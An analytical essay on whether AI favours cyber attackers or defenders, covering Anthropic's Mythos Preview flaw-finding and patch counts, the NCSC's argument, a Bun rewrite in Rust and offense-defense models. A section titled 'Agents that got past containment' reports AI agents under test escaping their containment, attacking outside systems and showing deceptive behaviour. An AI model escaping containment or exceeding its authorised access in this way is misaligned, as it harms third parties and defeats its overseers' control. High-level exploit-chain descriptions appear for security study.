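When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, it limited access because of concerns about how well the model could find and exploit flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The companies chosen for Project Glasswing used the model to search their own software for flaws.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the false-alarm rate lower than that of human testers.

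Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and found 23,019 suspected flaws, of which Mythos Preview rated 6,202 high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real. They agreed that 1,094 were high or critical, so the model was better at recognising flaws than at judging their severity.

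This is strong evidence that the model can find real flaws. Nine in ten of the reviewed reports were correct, whereas the small models in Fort's test often reported flaws in code that had already been repaired. The rate could be lower for the unchecked reports if the reviewers began with the most convincing ones. It also does not measure how many flaws the model missed, which matters more to anyone who hopes to remove them all.

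Mythos Preview also exploited some of the flaws it found. One was in wolfSSL, an encryption library with a reputation for security that runs on billions of devices. The model wrote an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a fake bank site would look genuine. The flaw has since been patched. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic was most concerned by the model's ability to use flaws to gain limited powers, such as reading memory that should be out of reach, and then combine these into a complete attack.

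Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* describes a more elaborate case involving an unreleased Anthropic model. The model combined four flaws in Chrome so that loading a web page could start a program outside the browser's sandbox, the barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer. It also built attacks on Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, including one that extracted data from a locked Android phone. Anthropic says it ran these tests in a laboratory and reported the flaws before publishing. It announced the results itself, and Root.cz mentions no independent repetition.

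Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview for this. In its April announcement, which Rathod (2026) quotes on his blog, Anthropic called the skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" and said the improvements that make the model better at patching flaws also make it better at exploiting them. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in the Firefox exploit test show that the change was abrupt.

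If Anthropic's account is right, it supports the fifth premise, because a developer who wanted only a better programmer would have ended up with a better attacker too. But outsiders can't check the account without seeing the training data. A model that was "not explicitly trained" to attack software could also still have learned how from that data, since the public internet contains thousands of descriptions of exploits.

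### How many flaws had patches

Repairs came much more slowly than reports. In May, the engineer Alan Coopersmith posted figures from Anthropic's public dashboard to an open-source security mailing list. They show that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026).

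Partners found far more flaws in their own software. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that they found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's search of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the software's makers had released about 9,300 patches, and that the figures came from only 33 organisations.

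The lowest count comes from VulnCheck, a security company that tracks vulnerabilities. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that, as of November 9, 217 of the 37,966 findings on Anthropic's list were marked as fixed.

| What the count covers | Date | Flaws | Known patches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects (Coopersmith) | May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
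| Flaws reported to open-source projects (Anthropic) | November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Partners' software and open-source search (Punto Informatico) | October | about 135,000 | about 9,300 | 7% |
| Everything on Anthropic's list (VulnCheck) | November 9 | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

VulnCheck's percentage probably makes the repairs look worse than they were. The list has more than seven times as many entries as the number of flaws Anthropic said it had reported to maintainers, and maintainers can't repair flaws they haven't heard about. It is unclear why VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes when Anthropic counts 629.

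Even by Anthropic's own figures, most of the reported flaws had no known patch by November. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of known patches: maintainers normally get 90 days before details become public, some patches appear without an announcement, and open-source maintainers are overloaded. The 90-day period no longer explains much, because by November maintainers had known about the 1,596 flaws reported by May for more than five months. Even if all 629 known patches had fixed flaws from that group, 967 of them, or about 60%, would still have had no known patch.

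In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier calls it strange that almost nothing had a patch, finds "something fishy about the data", and objects that Anthropic asks readers to trust it without releasing details. Later evidence partly supports him. VulnCheck reports that Anthropic has marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419. VulnCheck had earlier found patches that predated Anthropic's reports, including one for a flaw in the OpenSSL library that AISLE had already discovered and fixed. The totals therefore overstate Glasswing's contribution. The overlap also shows that other people with AI tools can find the same flaws, which makes slow repair more dangerous.

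### Firefox and curl

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had much less trouble with repairs. In March it fixed more than 100 bugs that Anthropic's Claude had found, 22 of them security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). In April it released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 more flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla counted 423 security fixes that month, compared with about 420 over the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

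Many of these flaws were probably minor. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reports that the official notice for Firefox 150 lists just over 40 entries from the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and credits only three to Claude. Some of the rest may be in code that no attacker could reach. Mozilla would still want to fix them, because a small flaw can form part of a chain like the one in Chrome.

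The improvement in AI-written bug reports surprised Mozilla's engineers. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that only months earlier, open-source projects knew such reports mainly as "unwanted slop". A passage quoted by Willison (2026) explains that bad reports do so much harm because anyone can easily have a model produce one, but a maintainer needs a lot of time to answer it.

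Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, said that the flaws are finite and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Any fixed program does have a finite number of flaws, but nobody knows the number, and Firefox gets new code all the time. Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws, and a stronger model then found 271 in much the same program. So a model that stops finding flaws may have reached the limit of its own ability, and the next model may find more.

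Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, analysed 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its checked findings are real. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic also sends some maintainers unchecked reports, which it says they requested. By May it had sent 1,129 of these.

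The two sides may also disagree about the specification, because the model has less information than curl's maintainer about what the program is meant to forbid. For example, a model might report that someone can crash the clinic's billing program by editing its settings file. If only the clinic's manager can edit that file, the crash is a nuisance but doesn't give an attacker access.

### The NCSC's argument

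In September, Dave Chismon, a technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained why AI may help attackers sooner than defenders in a blog post, "One does not simply defend agentically". Martin (2026) summarises the post in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Chismon begins with the maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. It comes from Thomas Dullien, known to other hackers as Halvar Flake, who also wrote the proof about the password server.

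Part of the argument is that attack has a clear measure of success and defence often doesn't, which resembles the argument about rewards in training. The rest is about permission to act. Attackers lose little when an attempt fails, whereas defenders act on the live systems they want to protect, and a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down a business as thoroughly as an attack. Chismon remarks that a company's board would see little difference between the two, and he therefore thinks that a human has to weigh each action and answer for it.

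At the clinic, an AI could correct the login form's database query in seconds. But the flaw would stay open until someone checked that the appointment and billing programs still worked with the change, and the clinic's contract with its software supplier might forbid it altogether.

Anthropic's figures fit this explanation. Customers of its Claude Security product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks of launch. Over a somewhat longer period, open-source maintainers patched 75 of the 530 severe flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Opus 4.7 is the weaker model, but Anthropic points out that its customers were repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The comparison is rough, because the first figure includes flaws of every severity and Anthropic doesn't say how many the customers left unpatched.

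Staff at security vendors objected to parts of the argument in Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replied that attackers can't safely run an agent unsupervised either, because it might scan the wrong target or leave evidence that leads to an arrest. An engineer whose agent breaks the office network faces, at worst, a reprimand or a lawsuit. Krell's argument applies to criminals within reach of the police but much less to government hackers, and the risk of arrest wouldn't restrain an AI acting on its own. Lydia Zhang of Ridge Security, which sells automated security testing, said that combining such a tool with a coding agent had reduced one organisation's critical flaws from ten to none in four runs.

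Chismon suggests starting with actions that are easy to reverse or only advise a human, such as summarising reports of new threats. He also wants research to prove that actions thought to be low-risk really are. For example, he asks in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* whether an AI could examine a program and identify every network connection the program could ever make. The owner could then block all other connections without fear of breaking anything.

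This turns a political problem back into a technical one, because it requires a proof about legacy software. Like a general verifier, such a tool would also help attackers, who could use it to look for unexpected connections to exploit.

### The Bun port

While Anthropic's partners removed flaws one at a time, Jarred Sumner tried to remove a whole class of them from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he is not a neutral source.

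In Zig, programmers must decide when a program has finished with a piece of memory. Suppose the clinic's server keeps a patient's record in memory, releases that memory when she logs out, and later reads it again by mistake. By then, it may hold another patient's record. This mistake is a *use-after-free*. An attacker who can influence what fills the released memory can sometimes use this bug to take control of the program. Releasing the same memory twice, a *double-free*, can be just as dangerous. Bun had had many bugs of both kinds.

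In Rust, every piece of memory has an owner, and the program releases the memory automatically when the owner is no longer in use. Other parts of the program may borrow access, but the compiler rejects any program unless it can establish that the borrowing ends before the release. Rust also checks list positions as the program runs, so a program that tries to read or write past the end of a list stops with an error.

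The compiler thus works much like a proof checker for a narrow specification about memory. It rejects some harmless programs along with the dangerous ones, and whoever writes the program has to find a version that passes. This is a modest form of secure construction that doesn't require knowing where the old flaws were. In one case, the translation carried over a mistake from the Zig code that could make the program write past the end of a list, and an unrelated error in the port triggered it. The Rust version checked for this and stopped, while the Zig version, which ran without such checks on Mac and Linux computers, would have overwritten other memory.

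Much remains outside this protection. By Bun's count, about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for some of what the compiler normally checks. Most of these blocks are a single line that deals with code in C or C++. Bun still depends on large libraries in those languages, including the engine that runs JavaScript. If a program stops when it hits an error, an attacker who can trigger the error can shut it down. Safe Rust also doesn't prevent mistakes in logic, so the clinic's login form would still compile with its flaw.

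The translation also introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, mostly where similar code behaves differently in the two languages. For example, one kind of check always runs in Zig, but its closest Rust equivalent is left out of the finished program, along with any code inside it. This broke a convenience for web developers in Bun, but the same mistake in a login program could remove the step that locks an account after repeated wrong passwords.

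Some flaw finding was therefore still necessary. One instance of Claude wrote each piece of code, and at least two others reviewed it, assuming it was wrong. One piece compiled without errors even though it passed a C library an address to use later, and Rust then freed the memory at that address. The compiler can't check what a C library will do, but a reviewing instance recognised the use-after-free. After the port, Claude did 11 rounds of security review on Bun. A testing tool also ran Bun's parsers for various file formats 100 billion times on generated input, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

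The port mainly shows an AI building software, with some finding and repairing of flaws in the parts the compiler can't check. It isn't an example of an AI that can build but not attack, because Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with safeguards. Claude Opus 5.5, a related model, also needs safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that when Anthropic tested the model on planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, its default filters blocked all 50 attempts, but it completed 34 of them with the access that approved testers get. A model less skilled at attacking might have managed the same port, since the compiler did much of the security work, but Sumner's account isn't enough to tell.

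### Agents that got past containment

In July, OpenAI agents under test got past the containment OpenAI had built and attacked Hugging Face. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Martin writes that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer.

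In these incidents, AI systems found and exploited weaknesses outside the laboratory, though often in unsophisticated ways. In most of the cases Martin describes, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing passwords or keys that people had left exposed, which a flawless login program would not have stopped.

The incidents are a serious warning for plans like davidad's containment vessel, because several of the best-funded AI companies failed to contain their own models with existing security methods. Their engineers presumably knew more about what those models could do than any hospital's staff would. NCSC technology chief Ollie Whitehouse warned that detecting such events afterwards "will not be enough".

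The incidents provide much less evidence about defences that an AI builds. The accounts give no sign that an AI had built the containment and proved it secure, so nobody observed an AI breaking a perfect defence, its own or anyone else's. An AI that escapes from a carelessly configured test network could still be unable to get past seL4.

They do bear on the seventh premise, that people have no good reason to trust such an AI's intentions. Whitehouse said that in some cases the models had shown "human-like deceptive behaviour". Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable says calling the agents rogue is dangerous because it deflects blame from the people who ran them. Both points can be true. An agent that attacks outsiders because someone gave it an attacking task and contained it poorly may have no hostile aims, but its developer still couldn't rely on it to stay within bounds.

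### Attacks

If AI can find and exploit flaws faster than people repair them, attacks should increase. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers had issued patches at record rates between that warning and September 22, when Martin wrote, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

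Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the NCSC issued advice on November 24 after a surge in attacks with *autonomous offensive frameworks*, programs that direct a group of AI agents to probe a target. Security professionals developed them for legitimate tests, and criminals adopted them because they are cheap. The research firm Infrawatch has found copies on 8,105 computers. The count includes any copies run by professionals, so it measures how widely the tools have spread rather than how many attacks they made.

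Yet these attacks had little to do with the skills that made Mythos Preview famous. The NCSC says the frameworks went after default passwords, leaked credentials and badly configured services, rather than new or known software flaws. A patch for wolfSSL wouldn't protect a clinic whose server still has its default password. Of the five abilities, this is exploiting in its simplest form, where the attacker looks for careless owners instead of flaws in code. The frameworks often ran on freely available models or on access bought from illegal resellers, so Anthropic's restrictions would have stopped only some of the attacks.

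VulnCheck attributes 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic's work, and knows of attacks using only two of them. The count of attacks includes only those that someone noticed and reported, so it doesn't show that the other vulnerabilities are harmless or were repaired in time. A spy who could forge website certificates would take care not to be noticed, so his attacks would be missing from the count.

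Several explanations fit the quiet summer. Defenders may have patched the flaws that mattered most. Criminals may not yet have had models as strong as Mythos Preview, or they may not have needed them while default passwords still worked. Some attackers may have been collecting exploits for later. November's attacks make the password explanation more plausible, but they don't rule out the others.

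Counts of flaws and patches can't distinguish between these explanations, and nearly all the counts come from companies that sell AI or security services. According to British government figures reported by TechRadar, two pilot programmes helped to find and patch more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, but that number doesn't show how many break-ins this prevented.

These results lack a comparison group. Anthropic chose its partners because so many people depend on their software, and such companies differ from others in money, staff and the attackers they attract. Firefox went from about 30 security fixes a month to 423, but the only baseline is Mozilla's own past, when its engineers also paid less attention to AI reports. A fair test would take a few hundred similar hospitals that wanted access to a strong model, choose at random which got it first, and have outside investigators look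 for break-ins at all of them over the following year.

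## Whether defences built by a weaker system can hold against a stronger attacker

Even if no AI can defend well without also attacking well, people could use an AI that is only a modest attacker, and therefore fairly safe, to build defences before anyone has a stronger one. Van Merwijk's symmetry thesis implies that this plan would fail, because it leads him to conclude that weak AI cannot defend against strong AI. That is false as a general claim, since a sound cipher holds against an attacker of any intelligence. For software that hasn't been proved secure, the plan depends on whether the weaker system can remove nearly all the flaws before the stronger one arrives.

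A stronger defender may also fail against a weaker attacker, so relative strength alone doesn't predict the outcome. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model developed.

### Garfinkel and Dafoe's model

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. One of their cases is the search for *zero-days*, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. In their model, a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*. Each side's finds are a random selection, and nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. The defender will also have found a share *D*/*N* of whatever the attacker finds, so the attacker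 can expect this many zero-days:

```
A × (N − D) / N        (A and D can be at most N)
```

For a program with 20 flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days if the attacker finds equally many | Zero-days if the attacker finds twice as many, up to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 18 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

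When both sides are putting in little effort, more effort from both helps the attacker, because each side mostly finds flaws that the other has missed. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, more effort from both helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border. A complete wall is worth far more than twice as much as half a wall, because an invader can attack the unwalled half. They doubt that missile defence works this way, since interceptors would probably get in each other's way before a ship had enough to block every approach.

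The last column is relevant to the weaker defender. Being twice as productive helps the attacker a great deal when the defender has found five or ten of the 20 flaws, but hardly at all when the defender has found 18. If the defender has found all 20, even an attacker a thousand times as productive has none left to find.

The assumption that the two sides search independently may not hold for AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that the defender benefits if both sides tend to find the same flaws, and they think automated tools might do this. In the extreme case, both sides find flaws in the same order, easiest first. An attacker who finds ten flaws has no zero-days against a defender who also finds ten, but has five against a defender who finds only five. Similar tools therefore protect a defender who finds as many flaws as the attacker, but a weaker defender is still exposed to the flaws that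 only the attacker finds.

Older figures suggest that human defenders found far fewer than half the flaws. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports an analysis by the bug-bounty specialist Katie Moussouris, in which the flaws that attackers and defenders found overlapped by 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature products. If these percentages are shares of the flaws attackers found, they correspond to *D*/*N* in the model, and more searching by both sides would have helped attackers.

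AI may have changed this quickly. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin describes a move from sparse to dense searching. His best guess is that Claude Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. He reasons that nobody had searched most of that code properly before, and that severe flaws are often easy to spot once someone reads the right lines. If he is right, those programs are past the point where more searching helps the attacker. But a program that had 20 severe flaws would still have four to six, and a stronger attacker would need to find only one of them.

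The model also assumes that the defender makes an effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result is relevant only if companies invest in defence. A browser maker will invest, but the clinic may not, however favourable the curve is.

### Twenty flaws and an attacker who needs one

Even an average of 1.8 zero-days is a disaster for the clinic if one is enough to open every record. A better measure is the attacker's chance of finding at least one flaw. Suppose the defender works in rounds, and each round has a 50% chance of removing each remaining flaw. The attacker then searches once. A weak attacker has a 10% chance of finding each remaining flaw, and a strong one has a 90% chance.

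| Rounds of defence before the attack | Flaws left, on average | Weak attacker finds at least one | Strong attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 88% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 64% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 22% | 91% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 6% | 43% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.2% | 1.7% |

The weaker defender here misses half the flaws in each round, while the strong attacker would miss a tenth. A successful attack is still unlikely after ten rounds, but the defender almost certainly fails if the attacker arrives after three. A weaker system can therefore win if it has time to repeat its search and the number of flaws is finite.

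The result changes if each round begins with an update that adds two new flaws. The defender still removes half of the flaws present, so the average settles at two flaws after each round. The strong attacker then has an 89% chance of finding a flaw after any given round, and the weak one has an 18% chance, no matter how many years the defender keeps working. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) goes further, discussing whether software flaws could be "dense" in the mathematical sense, like fractions, with always another between any two. This can't be true of a fixed program, which has finitely many flaws, but a program that changes constantly may never run out of them.

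The defender can check the update before releasing it. If every new piece of code first goes through ten rounds of checks, each new flaw has about one chance in a thousand of reaching the clinic, and the defender regains the advantage. Chauvin expects AI to make such checks routine, so new code ships largely free of vulnerabilities.

The example also assumes that the defender could eventually find every flaw. If three of the 20 are too subtle for it to recognise, they will remain after a thousand rounds, and the strong attacker will find at least one of them 99.9% of the time. Removing the other 17 makes no practical difference against that attacker. Removing them may still stop most criminals, who have weaker tools.

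### Spending and intelligence

A test by the UK AI Security Institute started a dispute over whether repeated search can make up for lower ability. The institute had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of its ten attempts, and the models kept making progress up to the token limit.

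In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig (2026) calculates that each Mythos attempt cost $12,500. He concludes that if more spending keeps producing more exploits, a defender has to spend more on finding them than attackers will. The title refers to Bitcoin, where computers compete by making enormous numbers of guesses and cleverness doesn't help. For Breunig, how much a defender must spend on security depends on what an exploit is worth to an attacker.

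The test only weakly supports such a general rule. It measured progress through a network with many steps, where a longer run naturally gets further. It did not measure how many flaws remain in one program after a defender has searched it repeatedly. In the example of the 20 flaws, an attacker who arrives after ten rounds will usually find nothing, however much they spend. Breunig allows for this by saying that his rule holds unless models reach diminishing returns.

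Even if the rule holds, the clinic need not outspend every criminal gang alone, because, as Breunig notes, companies that depend on the same open-source library can all pay to secure it. If a thousand of them contribute $1,000 each, they can buy 80 attempts of the size that the institute tested, while the clinic alone could not afford one. A repair then protects everyone who installs it. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, says that the 271 flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox will never again be available to attackers.

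Attackers can spread their costs too. A criminal will spend more to find a flaw in a library that a thousand companies use than in a program that only the clinic uses, because the flaw is worth far more to him. Schneier adds in his earlier essay on instant software that attackers already search across many products and reuse what they find, while fixing a shared flaw often takes cooperation among several vendors. He thinks custom software written by AI for a single user will help defenders because programs will vary more and outsiders usually can't get a copy to study. Pooling therefore partly conflicts with variety, since people who share a program can spend more on it together but can all be harmed by the same flaw.

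The programmer antirez rejects the comparison with proof of work. Enough random guesses will always solve a Bitcoin puzzle, but a model that examines the same code repeatedly eventually runs out of different ideas, and is then limited by its intelligence rather than by the number of attempts. His example is an old flaw that Mythos Preview found in the OpenBSD operating system. A missing check on where a range of data begins looks harmless by itself, as does a nearby arithmetic overflow, but together they lead the program into a branch that it should never enter in that state. When antirez tried weaker models, some reported the missing check or the overflow but did not work out how the two combine. Somewhat better models reported nothing, because they could tell that each mistake was harmless alone.

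If each search is a fresh try, 22 searches by the weak attacker in the example are as good as one by the strong attacker, and a weak defender can also compensate by searching more. If antirez is right, the weaker system will never find some flaws, however many times it searches. His evidence is one flaw and his own informal tests, but the Firefox results also suggest this, since Mythos Preview found many more flaws there after Claude Opus 4.6 had already searched. That comparison would be more convincing if Opus had received the same budget and instructions. Chauvin raises a similar concern about Mythos Preview's results in general, which he attributes partly to earlier models never having had the chance to search most of the code.

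Researchers could measure this directly by having a weaker model find and repair flaws in a set of programs until it finds no more, then giving the repaired programs to a stronger model. The flaws that the stronger model finds would show how much protection repeated search by a weaker system provides.

### Layers and shared paths

A weaker defender doesn't have to find every flaw if an attacker must get past several barriers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes the chance of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs". An attacker succeeds if any one path works, but a path works only if every step on it does. If a path has three steps and the attacker has a 50% chance at each, the path works 12.5% of the time. But with 20 such independent paths, the chance that at least one works is 93%. This is why the Alliance believes that attackers have a structural advantage.

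The intruder loses this advantage if all 20 paths have to pass through one component that he cannot break, because his chance of success then falls to zero. Developers used this idea when they put seL4 beneath the helicopter's camera software, so that the camera's flaws gave an attacker no way into the mission software.

Imperfect barriers can still help. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models an attacker who must get through a series of defences before the defender detects him. The ratio of the two sides' speeds matters a lot in this model, but the defender can compensate by adding defences in proportion. In a simplified version, an intruder faces 20 checks, each with an even chance of catching him, and gets past all of them about once in a million attempts. If AI makes him so fast that each check catches him only 30% of the time, he succeeds about once in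 1,250 attempts, roughly 840 times as often. The defender can restore the original odds with 39 checks, fewer than twice as many.

Defenders can also slow the attacker down. They can require a human to approve risky actions, limit how fast data leaves the network, or lock an account after a few wrong passwords. A lock that allows three guesses at a random four-digit code gives an attacker three chances in 10,000, however intelligent he is, so he will look for a way around it, such as a receptionist who resets codes over the phone. The calculation with 39 checks has the same weakness, because it assumes that the checks fail independently. The clinic effectively has only one check if a stolen administrator password switches them all off.

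### What experts expect

Experts disagree partly because they are answering different questions. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collects nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and considers how AI might change each. One argument for the attacker's advantage is that an attacker needs to succeed only once, and one for the defender's is that he must penetrate all the defences. Both can be true, because an attacker needs only one path to work but must get past every defence along it. Lohn concludes that the subject has too many sides for a single answer about whether AI favours attack or defence, and he describes his individual assessments as preliminary.

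In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) lean towards thinking the attacker has the advantage. They consider AI itself neutral, but think that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination than comprehensive defence. This argument is persuasive for a hospital group with old equipment and dozens of suppliers, but less so for a company that writes a program and can update every copy.

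Other models put more weight on what happens after somebody finds a flaw. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that better flaw discovery could help attackers more than defenders, and that automatic exploit writing is more useful to attackers than automatic patch writing is to defenders. Installing patches faster could matter more than either. This contradicts Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run result less than it seems to, because their model assumes a flaw stops being useful to the attacker once the defender finds it, whereas a real flaw stays open until the defender installs the patch.

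Schneier expects AI to favour defenders of new software, because developers can use tools that find and repair flaws as they write it. He is less optimistic about legacy software, especially in household devices and industrial equipment that nobody maintains or that cannot be patched. He suggests that AI could watch the data going into such systems and block attacks before they reach the flaw. That would be useful, but the weaker defender would again be competing directly with the attacker, because it would have to recognise each new attack.

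The cryptographer Matthew Green worries about the opposite outcome, in which defences become too strong for the police to break. ThreatCluster's *AI Threatens Government Hacking Capabilities Amid Vulnerability Decline* (2026) summarises his warning from August. Investigators now break into some suspects' phones by exploiting flaws, which lets them read messages without forcing companies to weaken encryption for everyone. If AI helps companies patch flaws faster than ever, investigators may lose this option. Governments might then renew their demands that companies deliberately build access into phones.

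Experts disagree about this. One objection is that companies also use AI to add hastily written features, so they may create flaws faster than they remove them, as in the example where each update adds two. One reply is that breaking into a phone usually depends on flaws in the underlying platform, not in the apps, and the platform's maker has the money and motive to check its code. Green's scenario is therefore more plausible for the latest phones than for the clinic's old billing program. The scenario can also be tested indirectly, since police forces and intelligence agencies would be among the first to notice if usable flaws became scarce.

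The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is more cautious. It describes growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in real attacks, and warns that AI developed for defence may also speed up offence. It says AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. It cites a World Economic Forum survey of 409 respondents in 57 countries, but that survey covered how prepared organisations are and doesn't show which side security experts expect to benefit. Even a survey on that question would be hard to interpret, because Schneier, for one, would give different answers for new and old software.

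### The order of arrival

A plan that relies on a weaker defender has to finish before the stronger attacker arrives. So far, AI's ability to attack large programs is ahead of its ability to write them with proofs of correctness. By April 2026, AI could find and exploit flaws in browsers and operating systems that billions of people use. It can also write software with such proofs, but the largest examples are a compression library and other programs far smaller than a browser.

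In Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Hackastrophe*, the economist Robin Hanson expects powerful attacking tools to become widely available within a year or two, followed by a period, perhaps a few years, in which much less software is available. He says people have known for decades how to write fairly secure software, but developers were in too much of a hurry to do it, and insecure programs survived because finding and using their flaws took so much work. During that period, the clinic might have to take its records offline and go back to paper and the telephone. Even the weakest defender can disconnect a system, and this stops any attack that has to arrive over the network, but patients lose the service.

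Chauvin also expects defence to win in the long run, after a rough period in 2026 and 2027. A patch shows attackers where the old flaw was, so anyone slow to install it becomes more exposed on the day it comes out. Criminals used to lack the time to exploit most published flaws. In 2025 the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack grew by about 240, while organisations published about 4,000 flaws rated critical. AI that writes exploits could remove that limit. Chauvin thinks flaws will eventually run out, but that AI agents breaking into live company networks may remain a problem for much longer, since they can also use stolen passwords and deceptive messages.

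Getting users to replace legacy software would take longer than rewriting it. An AI translated Bun's half a million lines in 11 days, but Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that a lack of methods has not been the main obstacle since the 1970s, when most of the methods for building largely secure systems already existed. By the time anyone wanted to use them widely, the world had built trillions of dollars' worth of software on insecure foundations, and few customers will adopt a system that requires replacing everything at once.

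Peterson and colleagues hope for a "genetic takeover", in which a secure system grows alongside the old one, works with it and gradually makes it unnecessary, as personal computers did with mainframes. But they do not expect a disaster to speed up the change. They think that after a major breach, organisations are more likely to spend more on familiar methods that don't work, because untried methods look risky in an emergency.

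None of these writers gives a firm estimate of how long replacement would take. If organisations replaced 20% of their remaining legacy software each year, about a third would still be in use after five years and about a tenth after ten. Patching the old programs is faster in principle, but the earlier example reached ten rounds by assuming that each round removes half the flaws. By November 2026, Anthropic knew of patches for only about 12% of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. If each round removed 12% of the flaws, reaching the same level of safety would take 55 rounds.

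Even with ciphers, the best case for the weaker defender, security depends on how fast people can replace a broken standard. In October, Willison (2026) quoted Green's estimate of a 15% chance that people will effectively lose confidence in today's public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Green gave a 1% chance that secure public-key encryption is impossible, which would be worse because it would leave only methods that need a shared secret. He offered these as worst cases, and they are one expert's guesses. He worried that AI can produce an unexpected mathematical result far faster than people can replace a standard, even with AI's help, so they would recover only if they had prepared the replacement in advance.
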